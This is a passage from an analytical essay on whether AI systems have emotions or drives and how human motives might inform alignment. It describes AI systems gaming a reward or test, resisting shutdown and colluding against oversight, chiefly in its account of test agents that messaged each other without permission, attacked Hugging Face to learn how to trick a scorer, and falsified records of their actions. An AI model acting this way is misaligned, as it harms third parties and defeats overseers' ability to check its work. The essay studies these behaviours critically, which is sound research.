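Sofroniew and colleagues did not find a lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant. The patterns mostly followed the emotion relevant to the text the model was processing or about to produce, and the same patterns appeared for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker was talking about something else. It worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in a form that these methods miss, or the model could reconstruct the emotion from earlier text whenever it is relevant.

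The results fit the idea that the model uses what it learnt about people to play a character. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the patterns still matter, because the model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes the work. They use the term "functional emotions" to mean that the model behaves somewhat like a person under the influence of an emotion, and they do not claim that it feels anything.

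### Do these representations amount to emotions?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. They argue that the two main functions of emotions are to interpret a situation, for instance as a threat, and to reorganise how a person responds to it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these effects last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something like the interpreting, but they deny that its representations reorganise processing, because the model goes through the same fixed sequence of computations for every word.

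Some accounts of emotion do not require a body or conscious feeling. On these accounts, a crowd can be afraid if its members together focus on a threat, decide faster and stay in that state for some time. A language model that showed such changes would also be afraid in this sense.

Their conclusion about reorganisation goes beyond the evidence. The fixed sequence prevents the model from spending less computation on a single word, but a model that reasons in writing before it acts could still decide faster by writing less, or narrow its attention by considering fewer options. Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured what the model did, so their results do not show whether these changes occurred. The frantic reasoning of the less "calm" model suggests that at least some did. Researchers could test this by measuring how long a steered model deliberates, how many options it considers, which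 parts of the prompt it uses, and how long any change lasts after the steering stops.

Goldenberg and Gross also object that Claude's patterns are too consistent. Studies of the human brain have not found a uniform pattern of activity for each emotion, and the same emotion varies between people and occasions. This objection is weaker, because Sofroniew and colleagues produced each pattern by averaging over 1,200 stories, and an average can be computed however much the individual cases vary.

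Zare accepts that language models have functional emotion but denies that they have character, by which she means a stable organisation of emotional dispositions. She thinks character requires three things: a condition that the system must regulate to keep working, a past that changes how it responds, and a model of itself that ties this past to lasting values. For example, a language model can write a warm thank-you letter, but a grateful person also remembers the favour and feels obliged to return it months later.

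Many assistants now store notes about earlier conversations. Zare argues that these notes are not enough to give an assistant a past if the model merely reads them as more text. She suggests checking whether an experience changes the model's later evaluations without further instructions, and whether the model distinguishes events it caused from events it only read about. These tests are useful, and a future system might pass them.

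She also cites evidence that the values models express become less stable as a conversation gets longer, and that researchers can adjust a model's character traits by altering its activity. The instability is the stronger evidence that models lack character. A trait that outsiders can alter may still be the system's own, since drugs and brain injuries can change people's characters too.

### Motivation without a body

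An artificial system may be able to pursue goals intelligently without any embodied drive. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence as a combination of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that motivation requires *grounding*, consistent links between the system's symbols and something outside them. A program that only predicts symbols has no basis for treating one state as better than another. But the symbols can be grounded in a digital environment, such as the internet.

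Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It could offer to fix other people's code, sell small programs, compare what each activity earns, and concentrate on the best. It would get reliable feedback from the world without having a body. They regard survival as the same general kind of goal, and think it made animals intelligent because it is difficult and lasts a long time.

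The example of a machine told to earn money makes a good case that a system can be motivated without a body, but it leaves out needs by assuming unlimited energy and computing power, which no animal has. A person also sets the goal, which ends once the system has earned the money, whereas hunger returns after every meal. If the system kept itself running only to earn more, survival would be a means to its goal rather than a drive.

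Ma and Narayanan treat emotion and consciousness as features of human intelligence that intelligence in general doesn't require. In their view, a program that cares about nothing could still be intelligent. Their position is compatible with the claim that only living things can feel, because a system could pursue goals well without feeling anything.

### Whether a drive is felt

A drive can guide behaviour without anyone feeling it. People normally regulate their breathing without noticing, and they feel an urgent need for air only when something goes wrong. An experimenter can test whether a drive guides a system by changing the drive and watching what the system does. The same experiment cannot show whether the system feels the drive without a theory of what produces feelings.

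Anil Seth holds that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, a view known as *biological naturalism*. The opposing view, *functionalism*, holds that the right organisation is enough, whatever the system is made of. Seth connects feelings with the processes by which an organism keeps itself alive, including *autopoiesis*, the continual production of its own parts. For instance, a cell rebuilds its own membrane. A robot may recharge its battery but doesn't make it, and a language model neither recharges itself nor makes its own parts.

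Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposing view in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*. They report that Seth accepts that a robot with a physical body could have real, non-biological homeostasis, though not autopoiesis, and that such a robot could be conscious. They think Seth thereby concedes most of what they need. But their agent has only a simulated body in a virtual world, so his concession about physical robots does not cover it.

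The agent has three needs and "survives" by meeting them. It cannot observe its simulated body or surroundings directly, so at each step it infers its probable state from limited signals and chooses an action. It decides which need to meet first by comparing the needs with each other and with the opportunities it expects. It then adjusts its plans for that need as its confidence in them changes, and handles the others with fixed routines. People do something similar when they notice a full bladder only at the end of a lecture, when they can leave.

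Solms and colleagues argue that several needs cannot simply be added together. In the squared version of Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an animal that is 30 units short of energy and 40 short of water has a drive of 2,500. So does an animal that has all the energy it needs but is 50 short of water. If a shortage of 50 is fatal, only the second animal dies, even though both have the same total drive. An agent with several needs therefore has to keep them distinct and decide which to put first.

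According to Solms and colleagues, feelings have three features that follow from this: they are good or bad *for* the system, they differ in kind, as suffocating differs from overheating, and only those with priority are felt. They argue that an agent with all three features that is also uncertain about its own condition would have a point of view and could plausibly feel something. Prioritising needs is central to their argument but is only part of it.

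Solms and colleagues considered testing the agent the way biologists test fish. Zebrafish return to a place where they received a drug such as cocaine, which does not nourish them, and many scientists take this as a sign that the fish like how it feels. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent will likewise return to a place where it receives signals that used to indicate its needs were being met, but they do not report having observed this. They accept that the behaviour alone would prove little, since an agent with a faulty sensor would behave the same way without feeling anything. Keramati and Gutkin's account of saccharin supports this caution, because it attributes the attraction of useless food to a mistaken estimate, without mentioning feeling.

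The case therefore depends on the mechanism, where the argument has a gap. Solms and colleagues compare needs that differ in kind with variables such as weight and height. But a spreadsheet keeps weight and height in separate columns, and nobody thinks this gives it experiences. They could correctly reply that a spreadsheet has no needs, sets no priorities and infers nothing about itself. But having needs, setting priorities and making inferences about oneself can each be described as a computation that guides behaviour. Solms and colleagues would still have to give a reason to think that together these produce feeling as well as control.

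Solms and colleagues fairly ask why a programmer's choice of goals should disqualify the agent if evolution's choice of our goals doesn't disqualify us. To answer, a critic has to name something that brains have and the agent lacks. Seth points to a living body that maintains itself. That difference is real, but showing that it matters to feeling requires further argument, as does the functionalist case.

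### Simulated storms and simulated calculations

People who doubt that a computer could feel often point out that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. A common reply is that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5, it does add them and gets 12.

A simulated storm gets nothing wet because wetness requires water, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation because calculating requires only the right steps. Before applying either point to a drive, one has to ask which parts of the drive require something physical, as wetness does, and which require only the right steps.

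A computer can carry out some parts of hunger but only simulate others. Food supplies an animal with energy and materials, and simulated food supplies neither. But a computer can really detect a shortfall, compare it with other needs and choose what to do about it, because these are steps in a control process. A simulated thermostat can heat a real house if someone connects it to the boiler. For the same reason, a character's simulated desperation can lead a model to send a real threat if the model has access to someone's email.

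Neither slogan shows whether the system feels anything. The storm argument assumes that feeling is like wetness, which a simulated storm does not produce, and the calculation argument assumes that feeling consists in carrying out the right steps. Each assumption needs independent support. Seth looks for it in what living bodies do to stay alive, and Solms and colleagues look for it in how an agent infers and ranks its needs.

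The word "simulated" may also mislead when applied to language models. Zare cites Éloïse Boisseau's argument that a simulation, strictly speaking, is something people use to learn about something else, as forecasters simulate storms to learn about the weather. A chatbot's anxious message does not usually serve that purpose. Boisseau was writing about understanding and speech, and Zare extends the argument to emotion. If the argument holds for emotion too, calling a chatbot's anxiety "simulated" does not explain what is happening inside the model, and researchers still have to find out by examining and altering its activity.

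## Predicting AI behaviour from comparisons with humans and animals

Bird and aeroplane wings both produce lift because of how air flows around them. If either tilts too steeply, the smooth flow breaks up and the wing loses lift. Someone who had seen this happen to birds could predict that it would happen to aeroplanes. They would be wrong to predict that aeroplanes fly south in autumn, because wings do not cause migration. Even the prediction about lift would fail on the Moon, which has no air.

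A comparison with a person or animal helps predict an AI system's behaviour only if the feature they share causes that behaviour and is still present in the new situation. The first condition is easy to overlook with language models, because the most obvious feature they share with people is their words, and words may not cause a person's behaviour.

### What people expect a model to be able to do

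A nurse who passes a hard exam on medicines can almost certainly work out a simple dose on the ward, because she needed arithmetic to pass. Burden points out that universities rely on this kind of inference when they use entrance tests to predict how applicants will do later. He also imagines a chess program that beats a world champion but loses to an amateur. People seldom fail in this way because they usually learn the easier parts of a subject before the harder ones, but a language model may not have learnt in that order.

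In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form expectations about models. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. Wrong answers changed expectations more often than right ones.

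Some of the expectations were reasonable for a person but wrong for the model. Llama 2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic question. It solved one puzzle about footballers swapping positions but failed an almost identical one. It correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone in the heart or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school. In each case, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

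A more capable model can give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with basic calculus and get wrong answers. A user of the first model sticks to arithmetic, which it does correctly.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to predict people's estimates, then compared the predictions with the answers of eight larger models. A model scored well if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.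 With this weighting, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and Alpaca 7B, which is smaller than GPT-4, came first, at 0.392.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The change in ranking is weak evidence for this, since the gap is only 0.013 and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, with predicted rather than actual estimates. The low scores of all eight models are more informative. At the 99% threshold, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it gets wrong, so these figures imply that people would have been about 60% confident, on average, in wrong answers. The models are now several generations old, and people may since have learnt more about what to expect.

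### Predicting success from a task's demands

A tester can predict how a model will do on a new task from what the task requires and how well the model has met such requirements before, rather than from what a person with the same exam result could do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Most concern knowledge or abilities, such as logical reasoning. One records how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. Another records its volume, because ten easy sums offer more chances for error than one but require no better arithmetic. The researchers had a language model apply their rating guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

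A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demand levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4, and its higher ability on the third scale does not make up for this.

For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models, using the model's past results, the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard each answer was to guess. The percentage of correct forecasts would be a poor measure of how well a program worked. OpenAI's o1, for example, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a program that always forecast a correct answer would be right 84% of the time without predicting any of o1's errors.

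The researchers instead used AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of their training and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of it. On average, their probabilities differed from the models' actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

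A version of Llama trained to make forecasts from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks. Its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and much further on new benchmarks. This fits the second condition for a good prediction, since the style of the questions changes between benchmarks while many of their demands stay the same.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. In the 2025 preprint, the forecasts for these two models had AUROC scores of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. If the 88% comes from those scores, it does not mean that 88 out of 100 forecasts were correct.

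The forecasts alone do not justify Zhou and colleagues' description of their explanations as causal, because a rating can predict failure without identifying its cause. A tester could check whether a demand causes failure by lowering one demand at a time, as in tests for auxiliary demands. The method is also of little use yet for predicting social abilities, since only about 300 of the questions required understanding other minds. And it forecasts only whether a model will succeed at a task it attempts, not what the model will do when it has a choice.

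### Three sources of self-preservation

A person, an animal and an AI agent may all act to avoid being killed or shut down, but for different reasons. Predicting when each will do so again requires knowing the reason.

People and other animals evolved drives that help keep them alive, including homeostatic ones. These drives persist after they have served their evolutionary purpose. For example, a woman whose children have grown up still jumps out of the way of a car.

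A system might also try to stay in operation as a means to some other goal, which would make staying in operation what philosophers call an *instrumental* goal. Steve Omohundro argued in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* that even a robot designed only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. He called self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that advanced goal-seeking systems will have unless their designers counteract it. A drive in this sense does not require a bodily need.

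His argument applies only if the robot understands that a shutdown would prevent it from winning, can plan to avoid one, and cares about future games. A chess program that only picks the best move in the current position need not resist. Designers might also give the robot a goal that includes stopping when told to, which would give it less reason to resist, but they would have to make sure it actually learnt that goal.

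The behaviour could also come from imitation, if a language model is playing a character who wants to survive.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by completing the system's goal or changing the character it plays:

| Source of self-preservation | Once the goal is achieved | When the character changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved drive | Continues | Continues |
| A goal that requires staying in operation | Stops | Continues, if the goal stays the same |
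| Imitation of a human character | Continues, if the character would still be afraid | Changes to suit the new character |

In both tests, something other than the factor being tested could explain the result. A chess robot that has won its last game might still resist if it suspects that the organisers will replay the match, so the experimenter has to make the result final. Changing the character may also change the goal. If a model plays someone who regards shutdown as going home after work, it may accept shutdown because this character cares less about the job. The experimenter should check that the model works equally hard in both roles.

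Mikaelson and colleagues' final-round test was a version of the first experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result counts against the instrumental explanation but not against imitation, because a character afraid of shutdown would still be afraid in the last round. Neither explanation assumes that the choice is a stable preference.

Training could give a language model agent something similar to an evolved drive. If agents that stopped early received no reward, training would favour habits that avoid interruption, and those habits might persist after an agent had finished its task. How likely this is depends partly on how closely training resembles evolution.

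### Does training resemble evolution?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known version of this analogy in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches among possibilities for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap holds water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for anything. People do search and plan, often to get things other than what evolution selected for. Couples who use contraception, for example, may want sex and companionship but not children.

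The analogy can be set out in four steps:

1. A process selects systems by their results. Evolution favours genes that spread, and training favours settings of a model that earn good scores.
2. The process may produce a system that pursues goals of its own.
3. Those goals have to produce good results only under the conditions of selection. A taste for sugar helped people when the main source was ripe fruit.
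4. When conditions change, the system may keep pursuing its goals at the expense of the results that the process selected for.

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model of this kind a *mesa-optimiser*. They say training may produce one, but do not claim that all trained models are mesa-optimisers.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It selected genes that help build a brain and its reward system, and the brain then learns from experience what to value. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the connections that produce a model's behaviour. Pope therefore thinks that training resembles a person's learning during life more than it resembles evolution.

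*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) also disputes the comparison between modern life and an AI's deployment. People today learnt to want ice cream by growing up with it and enjoying it. They did not form their values on the savannah and then move to a city. The equivalent for AI would be to train a second model on different data with different rewards, whereas the analogy is supposed to describe one trained model in a new situation.

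A "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in an AI system's abilities without a matching improvement in its good behaviour. People who expect one often point to how quickly humans outstripped other animals. Pope attributes this speed largely to culture. Brains had long been learning far faster than genes could change, but most of what each person learnt died with them until people became good at passing it on. He argues that AI developers already keep and build on what training achieves, so they have no similar gain to make from preserving learning that would otherwise be lost.

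Pope's objections seriously weaken the fourth step as an inference from human history. They also remove much of the support for expecting a sudden jump, though one could still happen for other reasons. A critic might reply that some AI agents now learn from notes and feedback after training, which brings back a second level of learning. That makes the comparison with evolution closer for those agents, but researchers would have to measure changes in their goals directly.

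The second step is only a possibility. Human brains show that selection can produce a planner with its own goals, but not how often training will do so. The third step is the strongest because it does not depend on evolution. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, good scores cannot show which one the model has learnt. The ConceptARC examples illustrate the same problem with concepts, since unintended rules also fitted them.

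The analogy supports a warning that good behaviour in training may come from a goal that leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. It gives no reason to predict that the goal will be survival, status or anything else that people want, because those motives helped human ancestors to reproduce, and training does not select for reproduction.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit software flaws. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It studied about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning, as well as messages they had exchanged without permission. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message channel,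 about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

The best evidence for this is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and had found a way to cheat. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method and reject answers obtained by cheating. This belief gave an agent that wanted a passing score a reason to continue, which an agent that wanted only the answer would not have had. The situation resembles the test in which an experimenter completes a system's goal to see whether the behaviour stops, though nobody arranged it here.

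The agents' reasoning also supports METR's conclusion, though less clearly. An AI system searched the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and labelled the reasons each one gave. These were the most relevant:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
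| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels overlap, and at least 86 agents must have had both of the two most common labels. The counts therefore show which reasons the agents mentioned, not which reason was decisive. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it.

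METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model also made up about 5% of the agents. But the agents had little obvious reason to disguise their motives. They wrote openly about cheating and did not seem to expect the scorer to read their reasoning. That makes the reasoning more credible but does not prove that their stated reasons caused their actions.

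Several other motives could explain at least part of the attack. If the agents had wanted power or resources for their own sake, they should have kept using their access even when it didn't help them learn about the scorer. Their activity did fall when the attack produced nothing they could use to trick the scorer. But a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons METR could not discover, so the fall is not conclusive evidence against this motive.

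Agents may also have joined because others asked them to. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some cases. An agent that tended to cooperate could have adopted the group's stated purpose along with its assignment. Its reasoning would then mention the scorer even if it joined because of the request. Testing an agent alone, with the same task and the same belief about the scorer, would help separate these motives.

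A drive for self-preservation fits the evidence poorly. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn about the scorer. One that expected the scorer to reject its work reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The instrumental explanation predicts this, because an agent that can no longer reach its goal has little reason to keep running. An agent imitating a loyal team member would also behave this way. Other agents were reluctant to make such sacrifices, and one abandoned a risky experiment because the experiment might have spoiled its own chance of passing.

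The agents' main motive is also unlikely to have been to deceive people. They put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their actions, but in the cases METR examined, their stated aim was to trick the automatic scorer. According to Greenblatt, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Researchers could test METR's interpretation more directly by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the environment and telling some agents exactly how the scorer works. If agents attack mainly to get that information, far fewer in this group should attack, while a second group given the answers but no information about the scorer should attack about as often as before. METR could not run this experiment with the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

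Knowing the motive would not be enough to predict what similar agents will do at work. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Both were outside the scope of this investigation. If training taught the agents to look for weaknesses in automatic scorers, the behaviour may disappear in jobs without such scorers. If it taught them to win approval from whatever judges their work, they may also try to mislead a customer or a manager.

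## Using human and animal motives as models for alignment

The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have acted on a motive that nobody meant to give them. *Alignment* means giving AI systems goals that fit what people want. Some researchers hope to achieve it by copying the motives that lead people and animals to look after each other. Judging such a proposal requires asking which mechanism it copies, how anyone would build it, what evidence there is that it works, and how it could go wrong.

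### Agents that share each other's needs

People often feel distressed when they see someone in distress, and they may help partly for that reason. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) built a simple version of this into reinforcement-learning agents. Each agent had an energy level to maintain, and its reward was the reduction in its drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

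Their simplest environment imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a one in ten chance of becoming low at each step, and food restores it. The run ends early if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor:

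- one whose drive depends only on its own energy
- one that can also observe the Partner's energy
- one that cannot observe the Partner's energy, but whose own drive includes half of the Partner's drive
- one that can observe the Partner's energy and also has half of the Partner's drive added to its own

Adding the Partner's drive is called *coupling*. Its effect is easiest to calculate in their second environment, where energy is a number, the set point is 0 and drive is the squared distance from it. Suppose the Possessor is 0.2 below its set point, the Partner is 0.6 below, and a meal adds 0.1. Leaving out the energy that both use up at each step, the rewards are:

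| | Possessor eats | Possessor passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Without coupling | 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 | 0 |
| With coupling | 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 | 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.055 |

Observing the Partner's energy changes none of these numbers, so an uncoupled Possessor that knows the Partner is starving still does better by eating.

The simulations turned out as expected. The two uncoupled Possessors rarely passed food, and their runs stayed short. The two coupled ones kept both agents going much longer. The coupled Possessor that could not observe the Partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. The one that could observe it was more likely to pass food when the Partner's energy was low.

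Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two environments that required movement. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a Partner stuck at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an accident could leave either of them unable to move until the other fed it. Only coupled agents learnt to bring food to a stranded partner.

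Animals cannot read each other's energy levels directly, so the researchers also made the Possessor infer them. Each agent's energy produced an outward "expression" of five numbers, by a rule that was the same for both agents. The Possessor learnt to work out its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's. The table shows how many steps the pair survived on average in the row of squares:

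| What the Possessor did with the decoded energy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed it | 342 | 295 |
| Added the Partner's estimated drive to its own | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and gets no food starves after about 333 steps, so the top row shows practically no help. Coupling extended survival even with an untrained decoder, whose estimates were arbitrary. The researchers had not expected this and cannot yet explain it. Training clearly improved the results in the bottom row. In the middle row, the uncertainty (±558 and ±795 steps) is too large to tell whether training helped.

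These experiments show that an agent can know about another's need without being moved by it. They do not explain where care comes from, because Yoshida and Man wrote the Partner's need into the Possessor's reward. They had worked out beforehand that without this coupling, a Possessor in the food-sharing environment should always eat. The agents learnt only how to help, which took some skill in the harder environments.

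It is also unclear whether coupling would produce anything like sympathy or, as with the rats, only a wish to end the signal. If the Possessor could block the Partner's expressions, and doing so lowered its drive with less effort than carrying food, it would presumably learn to block them. A designer would then have to keep the Partner's need part of the Possessor's drive. Coupling an AI system to people raises a further problem, since the decoder worked only because both agents expressed the same state in the same way, and a robot with a flat battery does not look like a hungry person.

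### The case for vulnerable bodies

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) think that care could develop without a designer specifying it. Their model is the predicament all animals share. An animal is part of the world it acts in, so the world can damage its senses, limbs and brain. It will also die unless it keeps working to stay alive, and nobody can restart it.

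Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that these conditions can lead an agent to care about others. An agent that has to survive for a long time in an unpredictable world needs to keep its options open, because it cannot know which ones it will need. They call this *empowerment*, which is roughly how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. To preserve its empowerment, the agent has to understand causes, and causal knowledge carries over to new situations better than habits do. It also has to understand other agents, since they can expand or limit its options. Helping a reliable partner stay capable is therefore a good way for the agent to protect its own future, and it may come to treat the partner as an extension of itself.

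They expect such an agent to be careful as well. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to undo, but smashing the jar is not. An agent that has learnt to protect its options should avoid actions that are hard to undo, which include the most dangerous things a powerful AI system could do.

Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move around more, although no one had told it to value the pet's welfare. This happened when the pet's states formed part of the agent's representation, which the designers had again chosen. They also cite Yoshida and Man, but that study fits their argument poorly, because all of its agents had needs and could starve, and the uncoupled ones still did not help. One could reply that the uncoupled Possessor had no real stake in the Partner's survival,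 because its reward included no separate penalty for the run ending. A better test would use uncoupled agents that are rewarded for surviving a long time and cannot do so alone.

Even if such agents did help, their care might depend on the partner being useful. The paper mentions care for the elderly as a possible use, but a frail patient does little to expand a robot's options. The robot's care would therefore depend mostly on its coming to regard the patient as part of itself, which is the least tested part of the theory.

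Giving a system needs of its own also gives it reasons to protect itself, and Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that it might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful system with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be more open to correction because it shares our priorities. This reply understates the problem. In their theory, a state from which the agent can do nothing further has zero empowerment, so the agent should avoid permanent shutdown above all else. Designers might make shutdown more like sleep, so that the agent expects to wake up, but that would not help when they want to delete the agent or change its goals.

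### Bounded set points

An agent that protects itself is more dangerous if there is no limit to what it wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible and eventually turns people into paperclips. A homeostatic agent, by contrast, wants only enough to reach a set point. If that were 1,000 paperclips, the machine would be worse off making one more, like a full animal that eats another meal. It would have no direct reason to take over a steelworks for more material.

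A set point does not limit how far an agent will go to make sure it reaches that point. A machine that is 99% certain of having 1,000 paperclips tomorrow can still increase its certainty by storing spare wire, recounting the paperclips and posting an armed guard. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent must maximise its empowerment to keep its needs met over a long period. If they are right, even a limited need can lead an agent to seek ever more control. Designers could make the agent care only about the next hour, but then it would be little use for long projects. A set point also does not restrict the agent's methods, so a heating system might burn the furniture to keep a room at 20 degrees.

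A related idea is to make an AI system value additional resources less the more it has, so that it prefers a small certain payment to a gamble for control of the world. Suppose it values getting nothing at 0, a modest payment at 0.9 and control of the world at 1. If it gets the payment by cooperating and nothing if a rebellion fails, it should rebel only when its chance of success is above 90%. A system that valued control of the world at a million times the payment would rebel whenever its chance of success was above one in a million.

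A reader defended this idea in the comments on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes replied that it works only while people control what the system can get. Once the system can act unsupervised, it can take what it wants at no risk, so its caution no longer protects anyone. If people insist on approving its plans, it has a reason to propose plans that sound good to them. The reader conceded the flaw but thought the approach could still work if people trusted such systems to act alone. Byrnes answered that a system released this way would itself be out of control. That seems right unless the system's other goals are already acceptable, and limiting how much it wants does not make them acceptable.

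### Byrnes's plan to copy human social instincts

Byrnes would rather choose an AI system's goals. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he distinguishes between shaping the system's desires directly and shaping the reward function from which they develop. He has worked mainly on the latter. In the conclusion to *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he proposes that fairly simple circuits, roughly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, produce innate social reactions, and that people's moral thinking grows out of these as they learn. He wants to find out what the circuits do and give something similar to a future AI that learns as the brain does.

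*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* focuses on two of these reactions. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. *Approval Reward* is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about you, and Byrnes believes that pride, honesty and respect for norms develop from it. He would leave out the corresponding reactions to enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

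Byrnes thinks each reward would be dangerous alone. A powerful system with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. This worry also applies to Yoshida and Man's agents, since a strong enough Possessor could keep its Partner at the set point whether or not the Partner liked it. A system rewarded only for approval might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes hopes the right balance would avoid both results, but he does not know what that balance is.

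To build such a system, programmers would have to locate its concepts of human emotions, make it pay attention to people, and connect the two to its reward. It could learn sympathy partly by watching videos, but it would have to talk to people to learn to want their approval. Nobody has tested the plan, because the kind of AI it is meant for does not exist. The account of the brain circuits is also still a hypothesis.

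Byrnes discusses several ways that modelling an AI's motives on human ones could fail. The system might care about the wrong things, ignoring people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also behave well only while it could be caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, but a system far more powerful than people might never expect to be found out. On reflection, though, he notices that he doesn't mind annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares about taking pride in being honest, a motive that might persist even in a system far more powerful than people.

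Byrnes prefers pride that grows out of an existing interest, as when someone who loves wine becomes proud of knowing about it. An AI that hated being confused might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He distrusts the alternative, in which the system takes up whatever its chosen judges admire, because such a system could more easily learn just to *seem* honest to them. One man's introspection is weak evidence of how a machine would develop, and Byrnes says of his favourite plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he thinks the others are worse. His claims about the brain are easier to check, and he intends to start by using his theory to explain differences in human personality.

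### Hinton's mothers and Gopnik's children

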